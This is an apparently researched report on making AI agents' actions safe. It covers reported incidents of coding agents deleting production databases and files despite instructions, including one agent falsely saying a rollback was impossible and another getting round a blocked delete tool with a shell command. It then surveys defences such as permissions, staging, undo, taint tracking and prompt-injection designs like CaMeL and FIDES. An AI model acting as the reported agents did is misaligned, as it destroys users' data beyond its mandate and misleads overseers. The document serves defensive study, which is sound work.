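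Trusting an agent's account can also delay a repair. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing. He said the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate development databases from production ones. The details of the conversation come mainly from Lemkin's posts.

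### Later deletions with weaker evidence

In late July 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure.

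The comparison requires a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which Prisma can replay past changes. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead. Prisma explains that its software wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The reset wiped all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because the outdated files Prisma replayed didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

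A filter for words such as "delete" would not have flagged this command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that Prisma 8 removes both the shadow database and the reset command. Prisma's explanation makes the story credible, but the claim that it happened comes from one person. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also attributes its entry to a Reddit user.

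There is even less evidence for the September case, because its author has deleted the Reddit post. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. But the test folder it was clearing contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. The agent followed them to the originals and deleted those too. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the Git repository, so Git could list thousands of file names but not restore the files.

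In a case from March 2026, Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers and databases from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he asked it to remove duplicate resources and then gave it a file that also described an older, live site. The agent ran Terraform's destroy command on everything in the file, including 2.5 years of records and their snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. In Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt*, Grigorev blames his own decision to delegate such commands. This is a borderline case of overreach because he had asked for a deletion, but only of duplicate resources.

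### A study of 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

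The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They worked through 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and effects. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output.

One report could have several causes. The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and user review in 105. The model took a wrong action in 130 reports, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. It failed to follow an instruction in 56, and in 28 of these the software had dropped the instruction from the prompt when shortening a long session. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection.

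Static access policies that were too loose or too strict for the task were a factor in 130 reports. Guardrails failed in 147, most often because the harness's file rules didn't cover the shell (77 reports). An agent blocked from deleting a file with its built-in tool could still delete it with a shell command.

The 105 reports involving user review describe two failures, and some describe both. In 80 reports, the system approved actions automatically, for example because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that runs everything without asking. The researchers link this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the file contains.

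The 105 reports can't be counted as accidents that a careful reviewer would have stopped, because the causes cover all 290 reports, including those without confirmed harm, and a user who had switched prompts off might have approved the action anyway. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the agent's request would have included the word `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits. The word is a warning, but nothing in the request identified the volume as production.

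Among the incidents and attacks for which the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover, and 29% took substantial effort to repair.

### Conditions that recur

The individual cases have much in common, though few have all of the conditions below.

| Condition | Cases | Gate that could have interrupted the action |
|---|---|---|
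| A credential allows more than the task needs | PocketOS: a token for web domains could delete volumes. July 2026: the agent could reset the live database | A permission check that refuses deletion with that credential |
| Test and live systems are within reach of each other | PocketOS: work in staging reached production. Replit: the agent could change the live database. July 2026: the live database served as the disposable copy. September 2026: test folders pointed to live files | A check that identifies the real target and blocks live ones |
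| Nothing outside the agent confirms the action | PocketOS: the API deleted the volume at once. July 2026: Prisma wiped the database without asking | A delay, or a confirmation that only a person can give |
| One action reaches the data and the backups | PocketOS: the customer's backups seemed to vanish with the volume. March 2026: Terraform removed the snapshots. September 2026: the Git history was lost with the files | A block or delay on deleting backups, with a separate credential |

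The last kind of gate would not have saved the live data, but it would have made the loss easier to reverse. The confirmation has to come from outside the agent's session, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually send the confirmation too. Crane suggests confirming by text message or email.

The table omits written instructions because the agent can fail to follow them. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the developer in the September incident had said to leave the originals alone.

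### Why the reports give no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Suppose 20 shops report an agent refunding the wrong order. The reported rate is 1% if agents issued 2,000 refunds in that period, but one in a million if they issued 20 million. Zhong and colleagues have no such total for coding sessions, and they can't get one from public reports.

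The count of accidents is unreliable too. Some users never notice the damage, and others restore a backup and tell nobody, while a single dramatic post can lead to dozens of articles and entries in several databases. The reports also over-represent products whose users complain in public. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 and Cursor for 37, but these figures don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because they also depend on how many people use each tool and where they report faults.

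For the same reason, the table can't show how much each condition raises the risk. Broad tokens may be just as common in sessions that end without trouble. A vendor could investigate this by drawing a random sample of sessions from its own logs and checking them for damage, including unreported damage. It would first have to decide what counts as an accident, including whether to count the loss of a database that was recovered two days later.

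## Limiting what the output can do: validation, permissions, staging and undo

The shop can limit the damage from its refund agent without knowing how often such agents make mistakes. It can narrow what the refund tool accepts, check each call against the shop's records and restrict what the tool's credentials allow. It can also delay actions or save enough information to reverse them. Each of these measures lets some errors through.

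### Five gates around the refund tool

The shop should start by deciding what the model can ask for at all. OWASP advises against open-ended tools such as a shell. If an agent has to save its output to a file, for example, the developer should build a tool that only writes files. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, also recommends tools with a single purpose. The shop can replace open database and payments access with one typed function, which fixes the number of arguments and the kind of value each one takes:

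```python
issue_refund(order_id: int, amount_cents: int, reason: Reason)
```

This function has no argument that would let the model delete a table or choose a new recipient, but the model can still enter the wrong order number.

A schema check compares each call with the declared types and permitted values before anything runs:

```python
require(is_int(order_id) and order_id > 0)
require(is_int(amount_cents) and amount_cents > 0)
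require(reason in {"duplicate", "requested_by_customer"})
```

This check would reject the SQL fragment that arrived with order 4417, but not a well-formed value that is wrong. *Create a refund*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, specifies amounts as whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, so a model that writes 38 for a $38 kettle refunds 38 cents. The page also lists a third permitted reason, `fraudulent`, which adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. If the shop copied Stripe's full list into its schema, the agent could block an honest customer with a valid call. The check omits `fraudulent` because the agent has no need to block anyone.

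Business rules compare the call with the shop's records:

```python
order = find_order(order_id)
require(order is not None)
require(order.customer_id == session.customer_id)
require(amount_cents <= order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents)
```

As in the orders lookup, the software supplies the customer's identity. The last rule stops a $3,800 refund on a $38 order. Stripe also enforces part of this. Refunds can't total more than the original charge and can only go to the original payment method, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*.

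A repeated partial refund can still pass validation. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, documentation from the website builder Wix, describes a $100 order for four items at $25 each. The merchant wants to refund one item but accidentally sends the request twice. The API processes both, because $50 is less than the customer paid. To prevent this, Wix lets the merchant include the amount refunded so far in each request. Both requests would list $0, but by the time the second one arrives, the true figure is $25, so the API returns an error.

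The next gate belongs in the system that receives the request. OWASP recommends that this system, and not the model, decide whether an action is allowed, and that the agent act under the identity of the user it serves. The orders lookup fits this advice well, since it can run with the customer's own rights. The refund doesn't, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves. If an employee works with the agent, the request can carry her identity. An unattended agent needs an identity of its own:

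```python
payments_service.refund(order.charge_id, amount_cents,
                        identity="support-agent")
# the service refuses this identity anything above $50
```

If the payments company offers no such limit, the shop can put its own small service in front of the API and keep the real key there. But authorisation checks who is making a request, not why, so a planted instruction can still trick the agent into misusing the permissions it has, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

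Finally, the shop can limit the number and total value of refunds:

```python
require(refunds_today(order.customer_id) < 2)
require(total_refunded_today() + amount_cents <= 100_000)  # $1,000
```

The software has to check and update the total in one step, or two simultaneous calls could each pass the check and together exceed the limit. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it, because they give people time to notice a problem. With these numbers, a group of fraudsters could still take $1,000 a day in ordinary-looking amounts. The limit would also delay legitimate refunds if a whole batch of kettles were faulty.

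### The right refund for the wrong reason

Suppose a customer's kettle works perfectly, but she writes that it arrived cracked. The order is hers, she paid $38 for it, and she has never asked for a refund before, so the call to `issue_refund` passes all five gates. An unwarranted refund can also pass when the customer is honest. She might ask whether she could return the kettle if she doesn't like it, and the agent might refund it immediately.

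The gates compare the call with the shop's records, which don't include the condition of the kettle or what the customer meant. More sophisticated systems have the same gap. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls when an agent's actions become final. The software does not check whether an action makes sense, but developers can attach their own test.

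*MemTX* (2026), a design for agents' memory, addresses the problem more directly and uses a refund as its running example. The software blocks the refund call while the finding that the customer is eligible is still tentative. This keeps the agent from acting on a tentative finding, but the agent can still commit a false one. MemTX includes a repair procedure for that case, but it is better at correcting the memory than at recovering the money.

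The shop needs evidence from outside the conversation. It could require a scan of the returned parcel for refunds above $20:

```python
require(amount_cents <= 2_000 or return_received(order_id))
```

Customers with a genuinely broken kettle then have to wait, somebody has to pay the postage, and the returned kettle doesn't show who cracked it. The shop might reasonably accept some false claims on cheap goods if checking them would cost more than refunding them.

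### Restricted access and what it costs

These checks apply only to calls that go through the refund tool. If the agent also has a shell or a database connection, it may be able to reach the same data without the tool. Limits on a credential's permissions apply to every route that uses that credential.

A read-only database account prevents the agent from changing or deleting anything, so the agent can't correct a misspelled address unless the shop builds a separate tool for that. Read-only access also doesn't stop the agent from reading every customer's orders. The restriction has to apply to the account, not the wording of the query, because a statement that begins with `SELECT` can call functions that do more than read (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026, *Can You Undo It?*).

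Row-level security limits which rows an account can see. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rule could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

The shop's software sets `shop.customer_id` at the start of each session, and a query for all orders then returns only that customer's. This resembles the query rewriting in the job-listings experiment, except that the database applies the filter. If the model writes its own SQL, it could change the setting and see another customer's rows. The shop has to block statements and function calls that change the setting, or tie the rule to the database login. The agent's account also shouldn't own the table, since owners bypass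 these rules by default. Even a correct rule makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer check whether other customers have reported the same fault.

Short-lived scoped credentials allow a few named operations and expire after minutes or hours. A token scoped only to web domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. However, someone has to work out in advance what access each task needs, and a long task can fail halfway when its token expires.

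*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design for running actions that a model proposes. It suggests keeping the real keys in a local store and giving the model a placeholder. The software retrieves only the keys needed for the current request, so a person who wants to send a Slack message doesn't expose their bank account. The prototype chose keys by searching the user's prompt for the name of a service. This is easy to build, but a prompt that only mentions the bank could unlock its key. *GoEX* describes finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions as an open problem.

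A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox did not suit the task in 41 of their 290 reports. Sandboxes blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. The agent's software then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turned the sandbox off permanently. Agents inside the sandbox could still delete project files or leak any credentials the user had shared with the sandbox.

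Overly tight restrictions can reduce safety as well as convenience. In one report, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Holding an action back

A gate can also delay an action until a person or program has checked its effects. A dry run works out what an action would change without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for managing server software, already offer dry runs. They suggest that more services use them to let people preview an action before approving it. The preview's accuracy depends on the service that produces it, and the data can change before the real run. A harmless-sounding command name is no substitute for a dry run, since one developer's database comparison wiped live tables.

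Databases can provide a more reliable preview through a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The software makes the change, counts the affected rows, and only then decides whether to keep it:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 4417;
-- the software expects exactly one changed row
COMMIT;    -- or ROLLBACK if the count is wrong
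```

If the model leaves out the condition that limits an update to one row, the count of affected rows might be 60,000, and the software can cancel the whole update. A count of one doesn't show that it was the right row, so a useful preview also displays the customer and the item. An open transaction can make other users wait for the same rows, so it is a poor way to hold changes overnight for a manager to review.

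Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate process removes it later. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting a volume worked the same way. The agent must not have permission to run the final removal, or it could skip the delay. Soft deletion takes more storage and more care with privacy, because when a customer asks the shop to erase her data, the data remains until the removal runs.

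For refunds, the shop has to hold the request before it reaches the payments company. Stripe lets the shop cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in its web dashboard, so the shop's software can't rely on cancelling a refund after sending it. The shop could keep each request in its own queue for an hour. Customers would hardly notice, since a refund already takes about five to ten business days to appear on their account.

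Mohammadi and colleagues compared holding an action with trying to repair it afterwards. They used a workflow that could send an email and made it fail in five ways, including a timeout and a tool error, so that the email should not have gone out. They tested each method on 500 of these cases.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Hold the email until the workflow succeeds | 0 |
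| Hold it, but with the wrong label on the email tool | 300 |
| Restore an earlier checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Send at once and compensate after a failure | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so holding messages did not block legitimate ones. The wrong label caused 300 mistakes because the software didn't recognise that it had to hold the email. Two older methods also let no mistaken emails through once the researchers had set them up for this email tool, so the result supports holding messages in general more than it supports Atomix. In all five failures, the software received a signal that the workflow had gone wrong. A convincing lie about a kettle produces no error, so the refund would leave the queue after an hour unless someone checked it.

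Holding actions also doesn't ensure that they all succeed or fail together. The payments company might accept the refund and the mail server then reject the confirmation email. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that software sitting above the tools can't guarantee that irreversible effects on different tools happen together. The tools themselves would have to take part. The shop should therefore send the email only after the payments company has confirmed the refund.

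### When the answer gets lost

Sometimes a refund goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. If it gives up, she may get nothing, or the shop's records may be wrong.

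An idempotency key solves this when the receiving service supports it. The key is a unique string that the software sends with a request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service saves its first response and returns it again whenever the same key arrives, unless the amount or another detail has changed, in which case it returns an error.

```python
key = case.refund_key          # created once and saved with the case
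stripe.refund(charge_id, amount_cents, idempotency_key=key)
```

The software has to store the idempotency key with the customer's case. If it creates a new key each time the model calls the tool, a repeated call will issue a second refund. Stripe may discard keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and a retry with a discarded key counts as a new request. A key also doesn't prevent a refund that was wrong the first time.

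In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while an agent worked through 30 customer-service tasks in an online shop. When each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or partial changes. Restoring checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, and the other methods completed 0% to 7%. In a separate test, Atomix helped most when an action had taken effect but the reply never arrived. The researchers chose the failure rate to stress the systems, so these figures don't predict how often a real shop would have failures.

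### Acting first and undoing later

Patil and colleagues made an early case for undo as a safeguard for model actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code or request that would produce it. If the software can reverse the action, a person can let it run, check the result, and undo it if necessary. They call this "post-facto validation". For actions that can't be reversed, they propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an assistant read emails but not send them.

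GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which is dependable but slower. Or it can save the change immediately and have the model write a second statement that reverses the first. Other users then don't have to wait, but the reversal may be wrong, so GoEX first tries both statements on a small imitation database that the model also writes. If the imitation lacks a rule that the real database has, the test could succeed and the real undo still fail.

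For web services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with one that undoes it. When an action is new, the model proposes how to undo it, and the software records whether that worked. The researchers say this allows the model to be wrong "at most once". Even one failed undo may be too many if it involves a $4,000 laptop, so developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. The paper describes a design and a prototype but doesn't measure how often the undo succeeds.

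The researchers acknowledge that checking the result isn't always best. Tasting a cake may tell you more than reading the recipe, but with an audit report the process matters too. The refund is partly like the audit report, because $38 on a customer's card looks the same whether or not her kettle was cracked.

### A filesystem that waits for approval

Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to files and measured the results. Their system, YoloFS, sits between a coding agent and the computer's normal filesystem, the software that stores and retrieves files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate area and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but only the user can commit them to the original files.

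YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If a build script deletes half the project, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else. Abandoned attempts stay in the record, so the user can still see what went wrong.

Staging can't help with a secret that the agent has already read, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. The user can allow or deny access to a path, or have the system ask when a program first tries to open it. The rule applies whichever command opens the file, so an agent can't get around it by switching tools, as one did when its delete tool was blocked and it ran a shell command instead.

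The researchers first tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, it failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being specifically told to look for it.

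The remaining three show more about the limits. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held the changes for the user, but the experiment didn't test whether users would have spotted the problem. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a damaging change would be harder to find among hundreds of legitimate ones.

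A second test measured interruptions across 112 simple file operations:

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS cut interruptions by more than half compared with plain Claude Code, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needed just as few. Codex runs commands in a sandbox first and asks only when one fails there, which explains its extra tool calls. The test program approved every request automatically, so the figures measure how often a system asks, not how good the answers are. They also seem to leave out the final review before the user commits, because the researchers counted only the points at which the agent couldn't continue without the user.

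The system adds little delay. Reading and writing large files took about as long as on a standard Linux filesystem. In a longer test with the Linux source code, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

YoloFS protects only files. It would not have staged the request that deleted PocketOS's storage volume, because that change happened on Railway's servers. It might have prompted for permission before the agent read the file containing the token, but probably only if the file was outside the project folder.

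### Rollback, compensation and disclosure

Even a local change isn't always easy to roll back. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, the person or program restoring it must already have permission to do so, and no one outside can have seen or acted on the change.

Their experiments with files show why a saved copy isn't enough. If a colleague edited a document after the agent did, restoring the old copy also erased the colleague's work. A merge that compared the versions kept both people's changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also destroyed a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the lost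 row.

A payment to the outside world is different because the shop doesn't control the system that receives it. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) concludes that a system can record such an action but can't restore the earlier state, so the system has to withhold the action or compensate for it. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The idea of compensation comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 work on long database transactions, and *POLAR* (2026) lists several recent systems that apply it to agents.

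If the shop has refunded the wrong customer and can no longer cancel the refund, it can ask her to pay again. She may refuse, or her card may fail. Even if she pays, the shop loses the processing fee on the original sale, which Stripe doesn't return. The shop should decide on these steps in advance and write them into its software. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for letting a model choose the compensating action and its inputs, since the model can get those wrong too.

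A disclosed secret can't be recalled. GoEX gives deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message. Their stricter view makes more sense for the shop, because the recipient may already have read the message by the time the shop deletes its copy or the visible post.

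| Action | What the shop can do afterwards | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the wrong order as refunded | Restore the old value and keep any later changes | A saved copy or an open transaction |
| Refund the wrong customer | Ask her to pay again and accept the lost fee | A queue, and limits on amounts |
| Expose the payments key | Replace the key, though payments already made with it stand | A key store that the model can't read |
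| Send one customer's address to another | Tell the customer affected | A check on the message before it leaves |

An interface can hide these differences if it puts the same undo button next to every action. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary applications, instead marks the steps that can't be reversed, so that users don't rely on a rollback that will only be partial.

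The last row of the table is the hardest for the refund agent to handle. The shop can check the recipient's address against the order before it sends a reply. But a street name in the text might belong to the customer who wrote in or to someone whose order the agent looked up a minute earlier, and the finished email doesn't record where it came from.

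## Tracking which data influenced an output

The shop could check that street name if its software recorded where each piece of data came from and kept the record attached as the data moved. Taint analysis does this for ordinary code. It follows untrusted data through the program and raises an alarm if the data reaches a sensitive operation, but it loses track of the data when the program calls a language model.

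### Why the trail breaks at a model call

An analysis tool follows data by reading code. If a function returns a marked customer name in capitals, the tool marks the output too, because it still contains the name. When the tool can't read a function's code, it relies on a data-flow summary, a short description of which inputs affect which outputs.

Nobody can write such a summary for a model call by reading code, because no code describes how the inputs shape the output. The shop's software fills placeholders in a prompt template with the email and the order record, and the model's numerical weights determine the reply. The model might copy the customer's words, reduce them to a yes or no, or ignore them. Xu and colleagues, who traced the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-22175, point out that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply as a source. These tools therefore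 miss every data flow that passes through a model.

The cautious alternative, which treats everything the model writes as tainted, follows a general rule:

```text
label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(input n)
```

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label to track data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. An operation called a join, written ⊔, combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is therefore labeled untrusted, and data derived from two sources may be read only by people on both sources' lists.

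Suppose only the shop's staff and the customer who placed an order may read it. If the prompt contains both the kettle customer's order, 4417, and another customer's order, 4418, only the staff may read what the model writes next. A check on the outgoing email would then stop a reply containing the other customer's street name. It would also stop a reply containing only the kettle customer's own address, because the restriction applies to everything the model writes after reading both orders.

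### How everything ends up untrusted

The integrity label spreads even faster. In the support agent, it changes at the first email and never changes back:

| Data added to the prompt | What the model writes next | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | A greeting | Trusted |
| The customer's email | The order lookup | Untrusted |
| The order record | The refund call | Untrusted |
| The payment confirmation | The reply and a case note | Untrusted |
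| An employee's request for the day's refund total | The total | Untrusted |

The email influenced the refund call by supplying the order number. The day's total is marked untrusted only because the email was still in the prompt. Security researchers call this label creep, the spread of labels to data that the marked input never affected. If the software saves the case note, the next session that reads it becomes untrusted too.

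A rule against refunds based on untrusted data would now block every refund, including the legitimate $38 one. The shop could protect the day's total by starting a new session for each email, but that would not help with the refund.

### PRISM: describing what came through

Xu and colleagues built PRISM to supply the missing summary. They can't observe how a model uses its input, so they compare each placeholder's content with the output and classify the relationship along two dimensions. The first is how much of the content survives:

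| Level | What survives | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The exact words | The order number, copied into a tool call |
| Semantic | The meaning, in other words | "Arrived cracked" becomes "damaged in transit" |
| Compressed | The main points | A two-sentence summary of a long complaint |
| Signal | A decision, score or category | "Eligible: yes" |
| Blocked or absent | Nothing visible | The model ignores the email or refuses to act on it |

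The second dimension is the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or executable code such as SQL. An attacker's command does more harm in a tool call than in natural-language text because software executes the tool call.

The researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions and added ten after reviewing 200 examples. Four of the 25 labels mean that no information from the placeholder reached the output, for example because the model ignored the content or refused the request. If a placeholder has only these labels, PRISM drops its taint. It keeps the taint in all other cases, including unclear ones.

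To build and test the labels, the researchers collected 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs from open-source Python applications. Every pair fit the labeling scheme. The placeholder's content reached the output in 93% of pairs, so the cautious rule would have been right about those.

A smaller test of whether PRISM improves taint analysis used 353 pairs from 62 files, each made up of a placeholder and a dangerous sink. Human reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink in 110 of the pairs. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real flows found.

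| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model directly (best result, DeepSeek) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM with DeepSeek | 69.7% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 (best result) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's best result works out to about seven missed flows and 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis gives 17 of each, which doesn't match its table. The comparison that uses DeepSeek in both methods is fairer than the headline comparison, and PRISM still leads by almost 16 points.

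The labels probably explain only part of that lead, since they clear so few placeholders. PRISM also splits the problem in two, so once the labels show that content came through, a model only has to judge whether the surrounding code carries the output to the sink.

PRISM describes calls that have already happened. If the model refused a malicious request in the recorded call, PRISM does not flag that flow, even though the model might comply in a later call. PRISM is therefore more useful for finding weak points in an application than for deciding whether to release a particular refund.

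### Sightline: measuring what the model read

PRISM relies on other models to label each call, which is slow and expensive. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced these labellers with a measurement from inside a model. Most language models are transformers, which move information between positions in a text through attention. Attention weights control how much each position draws on the others. The researchers prove that, in a standard transformer, a small change to a placeholder can affect the output only through attention.

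They also prove that attention weights alone can't show whether a model used a piece of text, because it can attend strongly to text it doesn't use and only weakly to text that decides the answer. Sightline therefore records the attention from the output to each placeholder, and a classifier trained on labelled calls estimates whether the model used what it read. The researchers then set a threshold so that the system misses, on average, no more than a chosen share of real flows.

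Sightline was tested on code from 2,103 groups of related repositories that it hadn't seen in training. Between 12% and 14% of placeholders did not reach the output. With the limit set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call, while a single labelling model took about 13 seconds and cost four cents per placeholder. Outsiders can't see a closed model's attention, but running an open model on the same prompt and output gives similar accuracy.

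In a test on an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the label creep, and a policy that blocked untrusted actions still stopped all 34 attack calls. The support agent would benefit less. Sightline might remove the taint from the day's refund total, but it should keep the taint on the refund itself, because the email supplied the order number.

The limit on missed flows is also an average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. That assumption fails when a fraudster keeps rewording emails to the shop until one works.

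### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

Some systems keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so they don't have to work out what influenced its decision. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different privileges. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

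Suppose an employee tells the support agent to refund the order in the latest email:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people who may read it.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
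4. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```python
email = read_latest_email()
order_id = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email, int)
order = lookup_order(order_id)
issue_refund(order_id, order.paid_cents, "requested_by_customer")
```

If the email contains an instruction to export every customer's address, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. But the email can still change the value of `order_id` from 4417 to 9020, the order for the $4,000 laptop. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL adds tags and policies.

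A policy could deny any refund whose order number came from an email. That would block the laptop refund, but it would also block the kettle refund, whose order number came from an email too. The shop would have to accept such numbers and rely on the account and amount checks it needed anyway. The tags are more useful for the reply, because a policy can require the recipient's address to come from the order record.

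These systems are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with malicious instructions planted in some of the data. The original CaMeL paper reported in 2025 that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL in systems of several agents, describes it as much more secure than lighter defences such as filtering the available tools, with a modest loss of usefulness.

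That drawback would be greater for an agent that runs an inbox on its own. The program can branch, but only in ways the planning model wrote before anyone read the email. A customer who wants a refund, a different colour and a corrected invoice may need steps the program doesn't contain.

### FIDES: hiding only what would spread a label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose its next step as the task goes on. It works as follows:

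1. The software labels each field that a tool returns. An order total from the shop's database might be trusted, while the body of an email is not.
2. If a field has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable.
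4. The model can also open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. A consequential action requires trusted data, and a message can go out only if every recipient may read its contents.

FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer. If the isolated model may only answer yes or no to "Does this email ask for a refund?", the email can influence the next step by at most one bit. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer but could not pass on an instruction. The shop might accept that risk when looking up an order, but less readily when sending money. The FIDES experiments did not use this feature because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

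The researchers ran 97 ordinary tasks on GPT-4o, then combined them with 36 malicious ones. The table shows successful attacks, excluding those they judged harmless or miscounted, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
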